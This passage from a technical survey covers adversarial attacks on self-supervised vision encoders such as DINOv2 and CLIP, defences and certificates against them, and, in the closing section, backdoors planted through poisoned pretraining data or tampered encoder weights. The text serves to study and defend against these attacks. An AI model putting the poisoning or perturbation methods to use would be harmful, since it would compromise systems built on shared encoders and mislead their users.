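The two measures often give conflicting results, and neither predicts impersonation well. Among the six self-supervised encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk (34%), the highest breakaway risk (0.41%) and the highest rate of successful impersonation after fifty steps. MoCoV2 had an overlap risk of 92% and the lowest rate of impersonation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also fine-tuned MoCoV3 on adversarial images in three ways. Its overlap risk fell from 63% to between 4% and 10%, but the rate of successful impersonation after fifty steps rose from 90% to about 95%.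 A low overlap risk is therefore poor evidence that a classifier built on the encoder is safe. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call for measures that better predict robustness on downstream tasks.

### Are self-supervised encoders harder to attack?

Çağatan and colleagues compare eight models, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. The seven self-supervised models learn to give two views of an image similar representations, and they differ mainly in how they avoid giving every image the same representation. SimCLR and MoCoV3 push the representations of different images apart. BYOL and DINO treat the two views asymmetrically, SwAV assigns images to clusters, and Barlow Twins and VICReg discourage different parts of the representation from carrying the same information.

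The table shows accuracy on ImageNet before and after attack, averaged over many attack types, and the relative drop on each task. Segmentation models label every pixel, and detection models draw boxes around objects. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Fall, ImageNet | Fall, other recognition data sets | Fall, segmentation | Fall, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
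| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 46% | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 48% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 48% | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 49% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 53% | 57% | 74% | 85% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 55% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 55% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 57% | 60% | 75% | 76% |

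Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are consistently more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet, but their results support this only for MoCoV3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins. Under attack, DINO loses almost the same proportion of its accuracy as the supervised model and ends slightly less accurate. SwAV loses a larger proportion and also ends less accurate. SimCLR loses a smaller proportion, but its accuracy is lower than the supervised model's before the attack and remains lower under it, at 32.1% compared with 34.5%.

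Other results in the same paper contradict the general claim more directly. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, with linear probes, the supervised model lost 53% of its accuracy, while the self-supervised models lost between 58% and 79%. The supervised model also lost the least on CIFAR-100. These results show that the ranking depends on the attack and the data, but a one-step attack is too weak to show that supervised encoders are safer.

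Fine-tuning changes the ranking again. When Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10 and repeated the one-step attack, SwAV's fall went from the largest of the eight (79%) to the smallest (17%), while the supervised model's went from the smallest to the largest (35%). For per-image attacks, a model's fall on ImageNet predicted its fall across all the recognition data sets well with a linear probe (rank correlation 0.79) but hardly at all after fine-tuning (0.12). For universal perturbations, the correlation remained high after fine-tuning (0.88). These correlations are rough because they come from only eight models, but they suggest that fine-tuning leaves weaknesses to universal perturbations largely in place.

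In segmentation, every model lost about three quarters of its score. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the network parts added for the task, but they didn't isolate those parts. Attacks strong enough to break every model could also hide real differences between encoders. In detection, the drops in the table come from one data set of photographs of people, where the supervised model ranked in the middle. On COCO, a larger and more varied data set, the supervised model was the least robust and lost 67%, while Barlow Twins lost 50%. Self-supervised encoders may therefore keep some advantage in detection.

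Robustness also varies with the encoder's architecture and between versions of the same training method. Çağatan and colleagues tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together. A large vision transformer trained with DINO lost 42% on ImageNet, compared with 55% for the ResNet-50. With MoCoV3, the large transformer lost 51% and the ResNet-50 lost 46%. Three successive versions of MoCo lost 71%, 52% and 46%. Çağatan and colleagues credit most of this improvement to small networks that the later versions add during training, but the versions also differ in image distortions and batch size, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

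### Attacks on DINOv2

DINOv2 is a self-supervised vision transformer whose representations work well on many tasks without fine-tuning. It handles many ordinary changes to an image well but performs very badly when the changes are adversarial. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change in *Beyond Classification*, using a small version of DINOv2 with a separate output layer trained for each of four tasks. They limited the attack to 3/255, less than half the usual bound.

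| Change to the image | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Error in depth | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 79.3 | 0.55 | 84.5 |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 78.6 | 0.57 | 84.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 94.4% | 78.7 | 0.59 | 83.8 |
| Blurring | 94.5% | 76.1 | 0.65 | 84.9 |
| Rotation | 82.6% | 59.5 | 1.16 | 28.6 |
| PGD attack | 0.0% | 10.5 | 6.41 | 0.5 |

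The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and the retrieval score measures how well the system finds other photographs of the same building. Both have a maximum of 100. DINOv2 tolerates some ordinary changes to an image, but rotation reduced its retrieval score by two thirds. The attack did far more damage on every task, even though a person would probably miss it and would notice the rotation at once.

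A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can have so large an effect. Take a function that adds up the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. Changes of size $\epsilon$ with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\epsilon$, or $388\epsilon$. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its multiplier, the sum moves by $150{,}528\epsilon$, which is 388 times as far. For very small changes, an encoder behaves roughly like such a sum. Blurring and compression also change the image in non-random ways, but nobody chooses those changes to push the representation in a particular direction.

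Belousov and colleagues mostly aimed their attack at each task's own loss. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, showed that one attack on the encoder alone does nearly as much damage. They used PGD to make the altered image's representation point as far as possible from the original's, after subtracting the average representation of many images. Without this subtraction, even unrelated images look similar to some encoders, whose vectors all lie to one side of zero. Colour values typically changed by about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

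DINOv2 outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. On the small version, attacking the patch vectors reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for segmentation reduced that score slightly further, to 9.2, but lowered classification accuracy only to 40.6%. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for one task transfer poorly to others. Their results support this only for the segmentation attack, because an attack designed for classification reduced the segmentation score to 19.8.

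Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a model that captions images and answers questions about them. They altered images to disrupt its image encoder, without running the much larger language model that produces the text. One standard caption score fell from 131 to 16. The model had described one photograph as three dogs on leashes near a fire hydrant, but after the attack it described a cat eating a dead mouse on a table. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 96% to 76%, but a model can still answer many of these correctly by guessing, without using the image.

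How well an attack made on the public encoder works on a fine-tuned model depends on how much the fine-tuning changes the encoder. With images from ten ImageNet classes, the task-agnostic attack left a classifier on the original DINOv2 with 0.2% accuracy. Pulfer and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Accuracy under the same attack rose only to 10.4%. After full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, it was 92.4%. MAE and MSN, two other self-supervised encoders, showed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning thus protects against an attack made on the original encoder, but Pulfer and colleagues didn't attack the fine-tuned weights directly or design an attack to survive fine-tuning.

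Attacks created for one encoder seldom worked on another, even within the same family. Pulfer and colleagues add that their perturbations stop working when the image is resized or flipped, which would limit their use outside the laboratory. But an attacker who expects resizing could include it in the attack.

### Does the altered image contain the target?

After a successful impersonation, the encoder represents a picture of a cat almost as it represents a dog. The attack may have added faint dog-like features to the picture, which other models might also recognise, or it may have found a pattern that only this encoder treats as a dog. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested these two possibilities on CLIP and related encoders, which are trained contrastively to give an image and its caption similar representations. The attack changed an image so that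 its representation moved towards that of a text naming a target class and away from its true class.

An independent judge, a ResNet-50 classifier trained with labels, then examined the altered images. For each class $a$, let $D_a$ be how much the attack raised the judge's score for that class relative to all the others. The evidence for the target is

$$S_a = D_a - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'} D_{a'}$$

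where the $a'$ are sixteen other classes drawn at random. The subtraction matters because an attack may disturb all the judge's scores without favouring the target. For comparison, Yang and Zhou blended images half and half with real photographs of the target class, which gave an evidence score of 5.7. They fixed 5.37 in advance as the level an attack had to reach.

The table shows results at a bound of 64/255, eight times the usual one. Alignment is the similarity between the altered image and the target text, as computed by the attacked encoder. The last column shows how often the target was among the judge's top five classes out of a thousand.

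| Encoder | Alignment | Independent evidence | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

FARE, TRADES, PMG and TeCoA are versions of CLIP fine-tuned to withstand attacks, while SigLIP is a separate encoder without such training. Ordinary CLIP had the highest alignment with the target, but the judge found almost no evidence of the target in its images. A stronger attack on CLIP raised alignment from 0.49 to 0.63 but slightly reduced the evidence. Across the six encoders, alignment had no consistent relation to evidence.

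The answer is less clear for the robust encoders. Within each one, images with a larger gain in alignment also tended to show more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. No encoder's average evidence reached the blending test's 5.37, but TeCoA and PMG exceeded the 4.65 that Yang and Zhou got when they repeated the test on other images. It is therefore unclear whether attacks on these two encoders put as much of the target into an image as a half-and-half blend does. At 4/255, no encoder's average evidence exceeded 0.4, so any recovery depends on changes far larger than most attacks allow.

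Petrov and Kwiatkowska's perturbations partly fit this difference. On standard encoders they looked like noise, while on adversarially trained versions of MoCoV2 some resembled features of the target animal. This didn't happen with the adversarially trained versions of MoCoV3. Yang and Zhou compared released models that differ in more than robustness, so their study can't show that adversarial training causes the difference. They also used only machine judges, and people might see more or less of the target than a classifier does.

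Yang and Zhou cite an earlier experiment in which an independent classifier never detected the target in the altered images, but did detect it in 64% of the new pictures that researchers generated from those images' representations. The representations therefore contained information about the target. A private classifier built on the encoder receives only the representation, so the attack can fool it even when no other model would detect the target in the image.

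## Training and adapting encoders to withstand adversarial inputs

The makers of an encoder can train it to withstand attacks from the start, or its users can add a defence after it is trained. The first approach requires running an attack at every step of pretraining, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Many recent defences therefore start with a public encoder and change as little of it as possible.

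### Adversarial training without labels

Adversarial training needs a loss for the attack to raise, and contrastive learning already has one that uses no labels. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, built a method called RoCL on this. It makes two views of each image, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, as SimCLR does. Write $\ell(a;\, P;\, N)$ for the contrastive loss of a view $a$ with positives $P$ and negatives $N$. PGD then looks for the change to the first view that raises this loss most:

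$$t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}} = t(x) + \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell\left(t(x)+\delta;\, \{t'(x)\};\, N\right)$$

The altered view becomes less similar to its partner and more similar to views of other images, so the encoder confuses one picture with another. RoCL trains against this by treating the altered view as an extra positive:

$$L = \ell\left(t(x);\, \{t'(x),\, t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\};\, N\right) + \lambda \, \ell\left(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}};\, \{t'(x)\};\, N\right)$$

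The first term pulls the clean view towards both the other clean view and the altered one. With two positives, the loss adds up their similarities, so one close positive can be enough to make the first term small. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, ensures the altered view is pulled in too.

RoCL trains the encoder against an attack that differs slightly from those a classifier will face. Part of the training teaches the encoder not to confuse one truck with another, though that confusion would not harm a classifier that only has to recognise trucks. Kim and colleagues reported robust accuracy comparable to that of supervised methods. Luo and colleagues later tested RoCL with Auto-Attack, a standard set of attacks that needs no hand-tuning, and found that it kept only 26.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 46.2% for supervised adversarial training.

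Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), also from 2020, did better by training on both clean and altered views and adding the two contrastive losses. Its attack can alter every image in the comparison, including the negatives. ACL also keeps two copies of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Separate copies help because clean and altered images can have quite different means. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A single layer fed equal numbers of both would subtract 2 and divide by about 1.4, so later layers would receive clean images centred on −0.7 and altered ones centred on +0.7. With separate copies, both groups centre on 0, and the network shares all its other weights between them. After training, ACL uses the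 copy for altered images on every input. It kept 37.6% accuracy under Auto-Attack.

AdvCL (2021) added a third view containing an image's fine detail, and used clusters of similar images as substitute labels. It found the clusters using an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and reached 42.6%. When Luo and colleagues replaced this encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10, AdvCL fell to 37.5%, no better than ACL, and took three times as long to train. DeACL (2022) pretrains the encoder without attacks, then adds robustness in a second stage.

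### The augmentation dilemma

Luo and colleagues argue that most of ACL's disadvantage comes from the strong image distortion that contrastive learning needs to learn anything useful. A tight crop of a wheel, for example, could come from either of two photographs of trucks. If training pulls the other views of both photographs towards that wheel, it also pulls the two photographs towards each other, so images of one class gather without labels. If the only change is a horizontal flip, views of different photographs almost never coincide, so training does not pull the trucks together.

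The same distortion harms adversarial training by making the training images unlike the test images, so an encoder may learn to resist attacks on tiny, discoloured crops without resisting attacks on whole photographs. Luo and colleagues found that the difference between the distorted training set and the untouched test set was six times as large under contrastive augmentation as under the mild cropping and flipping used in supervised training.

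Strong distortion also makes classes inseparable. Under mild augmentation, attacks at 8/255 can't make CIFAR-10 images of different classes identical. Under contrastive augmentation, the smallest distance between such images is close to zero. Some bird and cat photographs contain plain black or white regions, and a tight crop can reduce both to the same blank square. No encoder can separate those two crops, but the loss still penalises it for failing to.

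To test a compromise, Luo and colleagues varied augmentation strength from $s = 0$, with flipping only, to $s = 1$, the usual contrastive setting. A crop may keep as little as 10% of the image at $s = 1$, but keeps at least 55% at $s = 0.5$. Training at $s = 0.5$ reached 41.8% accuracy under attack, roughly halfway between ACL and supervised training.

Their method, DYNACL, starts with strong augmentation and weakens it during training, so that the encoder first learns to group images and then learns robustness on images like those it will meet. The strength at epoch $t$ (one epoch is one pass through the data) is

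$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of epochs, $K$ is the number between reductions, and the brackets mean rounding down. Luo and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$. At epoch 430, $t/K$ is 8.6, which rounds down to 8, so the strength is $1 - 8 \times 0.05 = 0.6$ and crops keep at least 46% of the image. The strength reaches its lowest value, 0.05, for the last fifty epochs.

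DYNACL also shifts weight from the clean loss to the adversarial loss as augmentation weakens. The weights are $1 - w$ and $1 + w$, with $w = \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - s)$. At epoch 430 they are 0.73 and 1.27, and by the end they are 0.37 and 1.63.

DYNACL++ adds a short stage to DYNACL that groups the training images into clusters, treats the cluster numbers as labels, and adversarially trains the encoder for 25 epochs to predict them. This reduces the effort wasted on telling one truck from another, because images in the same cluster no longer count as different. Adding the stage to ordinary ACL raised accuracy under attack from 37.6% to 43.2%. Weakening the augmentation instead raised it to 45.0%, and doing both raised it to 46.5%.

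The table gives accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier trained on each frozen encoder, with the supervised network for comparison. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked | STL-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.4 | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 |
| RoCL | 77.9 | 26.1 | 8.7 | 26.5 |
| ACL | 79.3 | 37.6 | 15.7 | 33.2 |
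| AdvCL, no outside data | 73.2 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 45.3 |
| DYNACL | 77.4 | 45.0 | 19.3 | 46.6 |
| DYNACL++ | 79.8 | 46.5 | 20.1 | 47.2 |

Luo and colleagues describe DYNACL++ as the first self-supervised adversarial training method to outperform its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10, it leads by a quarter of a point under attack but is 4.5 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, supervised training is still ahead. The lead is large on STL-10, which has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, and even ACL beats the supervised network there. Adversarial training without labels therefore looks most useful where labels are scarce. With labels for just 1% of CIFAR-10, DYNACL++ kept 47.0% accuracy under attack.

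The supervised network in this comparison is also old-fashioned, a small ResNet-18 trained by the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues. Carmon and colleagues had already reached a much higher 62.5%, though they used a larger network, extra images and a different attack. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses Auto-Attack, supervised networks passed 70% on CIFAR-10 in 2023. Those networks were far larger and trained on millions of generated images, so comparing them with DYNACL++ doesn't isolate the effect of labels, but it does show that the supervised baseline DYNACL++ matched was below the state of the art.

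Even with the changed baseline, the self-supervised methods may still benefit more from long training. Supervised adversarial training tends to overfit, and in Luo and colleagues' long runs its accuracy under attack eventually fell by 12 points, while DYNACL kept improving for 2,000 epochs.

### Fine-tuning finished encoders

CLIP is a natural candidate for robust fine-tuning because so many systems reuse it. TeCoA and FARE are two ways of doing this. TeCoA turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a truck" and runs adversarial training on the task of matching a labelled image to the right caption. FARE uses no labels or captions. It trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to give an altered image the representation that the original encoder $f_0$ gave to the clean one:

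$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \lVert f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

A FARE encoder's representations stay close to the original encoder's, so a user can put it into a captioning model without retraining the text decoder. Both FARE and TeCoA lose some clean accuracy. TeCoA tends to lose more on tasks unlike its training classes, because its loss trains the encoder only to distinguish those classes. All the protection is in the weights, so ordinary PGD on the fine-tuned encoder is already an informed attack.

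FARE's objective is close to DeACL's, and DeACL left a DINO encoder with almost no robustness when Kowalczuk and colleagues attacked it using CIFAR-10 labels. A low value of this loss on one data set therefore doesn't guarantee robust classification on another.

Fine-tuning on a small data set can also ruin the encoder. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) adapted a SimCLR encoder from ImageNet to STL-10 by several methods and attacked it with the universal perturbation AdvEncoder at a bound of 10/255. After the basic adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, the system correctly classified only 22% of clean images and 19% of altered ones. TRADES, a supervised method that balances clean accuracy against stability, reached about 51% on both.

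Gen-AF (2024), a method for fine-tuning pretrained encoders, reached 68.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under attack. Its effect on clean accuracy is unclear because Lei and colleagues give two different baselines. In their introduction, they say that Gen-AF reduced clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7% and raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3%. But their detailed results for the same encoder and data set put the undefended system at 66.1% clean and 46.2% under attack, which would mean that Gen-AF gained 16 points under attack and lost no clean accuracy. Users have to repeat the fine-tuning for each new task.

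### Combining several encoders

Lei and colleagues' own defence, ZePAD, uses three encoders at once. Two are public encoders pretrained by different methods, which the defender fine-tunes on adversarial images. The third is a new encoder that the defender trains only on clean images from the task at hand. Each has its own classifier, and the system averages the three predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from classifier $i$, its weight is

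$$W_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad c_i = m_i \, e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}$$

Suppose the two fine-tuned encoders give an altered image top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the clean-trained encoder gives it 0.5. The formula then weights the encoders 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09, respectively. Weights proportional to the probabilities would give the clean-trained encoder 0.23, so the formula more than halves its influence.

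With the SimCLR encoder on STL-10, ZePAD reached 82.1% on clean images and 73.3% under AdvEncoder, well above Gen-AF on both. The "zero sacrifice" in the paper's title holds on average, but the comparison favours ZePAD because the undefended system uses a public encoder that may suit the task badly, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on the task's own images. For photographs of house numbers, average clean accuracy rose from 65% to 94%, which reflects adaptation to the data more than defence. When Lei and colleagues removed the clean-trained encoder, clean accuracy on animal photographs fell from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended 85.0%.

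The same test gives reason to doubt how much of the robustness is real. Undefended accuracy under attack was 35.5%. Three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning reached 59.4%, and fine-tuning raised this to 74.7%, so more than half of the gain came from adding encoders that the attack hadn't targeted. The confidence weights matter little. In another test, a plain average of the three predictions kept 75.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 77.7% for the weighted average.

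In the setting that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders and the data used to pretrain them. ZePAD still kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on a set of twenty ImageNet classes it kept 52% on average and 31% with the weakest pair of encoders. This attacker doesn't target the fine-tuned weights or the combined decision. An adaptive attacker would differentiate through all three encoders and the weighting formula together, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

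ZePAD also aims to protect many tasks after a single round of fine-tuning, and partly succeeds. Accuracy on traffic signs under attack averaged 75% when public encoders were fine-tuned on those signs and 55% when they were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 instead, compared with 17% with no defence.

### Leaving the weights alone

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, defended DINOv2 without changing any of its weights. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector called a token. Pulfer and colleagues add ten further tokens that don't depend on the image, and train only those. If $\mathbf{r}$ stands for the added tokens and $[\mathbf{r}, x]$ for the image with the tokens attached, training maximises

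$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos\left(f([\mathbf{r}, x]),\, f(x)\right) + \cos\left(f([\mathbf{r}, x^{\mathrm{adv}}]),\, f(x)\right)\right]$$

where cos is cosine similarity. The first term keeps clean representations as they were, and the second restores the representation of an altered image to what it was before the attack. Training needs only 1,600 images and about 6,200 gradient computations.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by an average of half a point across eight versions of DINOv2, and by 1.5 points in the worst case. Under PGD attacks, the large version's accuracy rose from 0.3% to 62.9%. Segmentation improved less, with scores under attack rising from 4.5 to 21.2, compared with a clean score of about 45.

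But these attacks were made using the encoder without its added tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box because the attacker knows all the original weights, but the tokens act as a secret key that the attacker doesn't have. Resisting an attack made for a different version of the network is a weak test, which ordinary full fine-tuning of DINOv2 also passed. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could quickly train similar tokens and use them in a better-informed attack, which they leave to future work.

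Other defences process the image before it reaches the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) revives Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a printing technique that rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels, 0, 128 and 255, a value of 100 becomes 128, and a total of 28 is subtracted from its neighbours. This preserves the area's average brightness but changes most of the exact pixel values that an attack depends on. A Gaussian blur then smooths away the resulting speckle.

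Instead of rounding, diffusion denoising adds Gaussian noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it in one step. Heavy noise hides the attack but also much of the picture, and the diffusion model may reconstruct the hidden parts incorrectly. In one example from Belousov and colleagues' earlier study of this method, a boat disappeared from the segmented image.

The next table compares these methods on the small version of DINOv2, with attacks limited to 3/255. All scores are out of 100. The SIA attack averages its gradients over randomly resized, flipped and otherwise transformed copies of the image, so that the change it makes to the image still works after the image is processed.

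| Processing | Classification: clean | PGD | SIA | Segmentation: clean | SIA | Retrieval: clean | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 21 | 84 | 1 |
| Blur only | 91 | 89 | 70 | 71 | 58 | 82 | 75 |
| Dithering (3 levels) and blur | 91 | 89 | 80 | 72 | 65 | 77 | 72 |
| Dithering (5 levels), no blur | 94 | 78 | 33 | 77 | 41 | 84 | 61 |
| Denoising, little noise | 96 | 46 | 2 | 79 | 26 | 84 | 15 |
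| Denoising, much noise | 81 | 79 | 79 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 58 |

Dithering with blur protects classification as well as heavy denoising does, but loses 4 points instead of 14. Three-level dithering adds no protection beyond blur alone against PGD, though it adds about 10 points in classification under SIA. In retrieval, blur alone does better on both clean and attacked images. Much of the protection in these tests comes from removing fine detail, whatever the method. Dithering degrades captioning more. On PaliGemma, four-level dithering without blur lowered a standard caption score for clean images from 24.9 to 19.8, and raised the score under SIA from 5.8 to 16.0.

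Belousov and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on both methods. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they attack dithering by rounding the image and then computing the gradient as if it hadn't been rounded. They tried this with five different numbers of levels and conclude that the defence holds even in the worst case, but that conclusion depends on how accurate the gradient approximation is. A blur has an exact gradient, and an attacker can include it directly in PGD, so the high scores for blur alone are weak evidence of how it would perform against an informed attacker.

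Light denoising was a considerably weaker defence when the attack included the denoising step. Heavy denoising withstood every attack. But when the attack included heavy denoising at every step, it stopped working even on undefended images, which suggests that it had failed to find a useful direction. Each of its fifty steps used a single random draw of noise. An attacker who averaged the gradient over many draws would get a steadier direction, so heavy denoising may be less secure than it appeared in these tests.

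### What a certificate on representations promises

Denoising can also help prove robustness. Denoised smoothing is randomized smoothing with a denoising step before the encoder. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to the whole pipeline without retraining the encoder. The resulting robustness certificate covers only one classifier and one task, so a user with a new task has to certify again.

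Center smoothing, a 2021 extension of randomized smoothing, certifies the encoder's representation. It encodes many noisy copies of an image $x$ and finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the resulting vectors. The centre of this ball is the smoothed representation $\bar{f}(x)$, which replaces the most frequent answer used in randomized smoothing.

The proof is short. Let $\sigma$ be the noise level and $\epsilon$ the $\ell_2$ length of the largest change that the certificate has to cover. Let $R$ be a radius around $\bar{f}(x)$ that contains more than a fraction $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$ of the noisy representations, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations of the normal curve into a probability. By the argument behind the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, an attacker who changes $x$ to $x'$ can't reduce this fraction to one half or less. So more than half of the noisy representations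 of $x'$ also lie within $R$ of $\bar{f}(x)$. The smallest ball holding more than half of them, with centre $\bar{f}(x')$, therefore has a radius of at most $R$. Two groups that each contain more than half of the same vectors must have some in common, and a shared vector lies within $R$ of both centres. Hence

$$\lVert \bar{f}(x') - \bar{f}(x) \rVert \le 2R$$

For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the fraction is $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%. If slightly more than 69% of the noisy representations lie within 0.04 of the centre, no permitted change can move the smoothed representation by more than 0.08. The fraction rises to 84% when $\epsilon = \sigma$ and 98% when $\epsilon = 2\sigma$, so $R$ grows as the certificate covers larger changes. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee is highly probable but not certain, because it relies on sampling.

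Whether 0.08 is a small movement depends on the downstream task. The linear probe classifies an image as a truck when the first number of its representation is positive. An image at (0.1, 5) is still classified as a truck after any movement of up to 0.08, so the certificate carries over to the classification. A movement of that size can change the classification of an image at (0.05, 5), although the encoder is equally stable there. In general, if the probe scores classes $a$ and $b$ with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$, the certificate protects a decision for $a$ over $b$ when $a$'s score exceeds $b$'s by more than $2R \, \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$. The makers of the encoder can publish $R$ for an image, but only the user can check this condition.

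The certificate doesn't guarantee that the original classification was right or that the representation is useful. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has $R = 0$ and would get a perfect certificate. The guarantee covers only the smoothed encoder, so the user has to run the network many times for every image and train the downstream classifier on smoothed representations. Anyone who later fine-tunes the encoder has to compute $R$ again.

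## Poisoned pretraining data and backdoored encoders

Defences against adversarial inputs assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder. An attacker who can influence pretraining may plant a backdoor in it, so that it gives any image with a chosen trigger a representation close to that of a target class, such as "banana". A classifier later trained on the encoder inherits the backdoor, even if the classifier's own training data are clean.

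### Two routes into an encoder

Developers train large encoders on more web-scraped images than anyone could review. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image–caption pairs. In supervised learning, the person who labels an image may notice something odd about it, but self-supervised learning has no labeling step. Chen, Gui and colleagues point out in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) that scraped images often go into training without any manual check. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder's architecture or training method can still publish altered images where a scraper will find them.

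In 2022, Carlini and Terzis backdoored image–text encoders by poisoning their pretraining data, and Saha and colleagues did the same to encoders trained on images alone. Later papers differ on how little poison Carlini and Terzis needed. The Noisy Alignment paper puts it at 0.0001% of the training data, which for CLIP would be 400 pairs. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, gives 0.001%, and *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) gives less than 0.1%. The figures probably differ partly because making a model misread one chosen picture takes less poison than installing a trigger that works on any picture. Attacks on image-only encoders typically poison more, around 0.5% to 1% of the data.

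An attacker can instead release a tampered encoder. In BadEncoder (2022), the attacker changes the weights so that triggered images get the representation of a reference image from the target class, while clean images keep their original representations. The attack works only if the victim downloads an encoder from an untrusted source, but it gives the attacker full control of training.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of triggered images that a classifier built on the encoder assigns to the target class. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, cite 99% for BadEncoder. They also cite 62% for CTRL and 85% for BLTO, two data-poisoning attacks with inconspicuous triggers. In the DEFUSE experiments, however, BLTO had a higher success rate than BadEncoder, 87% against 84%.

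### How a trigger gets its meaning without a label

In supervised learning, an attacker can paste a trigger on any image and label it "dog". Contrastive learning has no labels, but it trains the encoder to give two crops of the same picture similar representations. Saha and colleagues exploited this by placing a trigger on pictures that already belonged to the target class. If the target is "dog", one crop may contain the trigger and the other the dog. After enough such pairs, the encoder associates the trigger with dogs, even in a picture of something else.

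CTRL spreads its trigger through the image as a faint change in frequency content, which survives cropping and colour distortion. Both augmented views of a poisoned image therefore contain the trigger, and the encoder can easily lower the loss by matching it. This moves the poisoned images closer to each other, and because they also show dogs, the group stays near the dog class. An attacker can poison an image–text encoder more directly by pairing a triggered picture with a caption that names the target.

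These associations often fail when a triggered picture contains other striking content, such as a panda. Chen and colleagues explain this by splitting the picture's representation $v$ into two parts. One part has length $\alpha$ and points in the direction of the target's representation $u$. The remainder, $v_\perp$, is at right angles to it and carries everything else, including the panda. The similarity to the target is

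$$\cos(v, u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and a remainder of length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking the remainder to 0.2 raises the similarity to 0.95, even though the trigger's component towards the target, $\alpha$, is unchanged. BadEncoder's training objective both increases $\alpha$ and shrinks the remainder, whereas earlier poisoning attacks acted only on $\alpha$.

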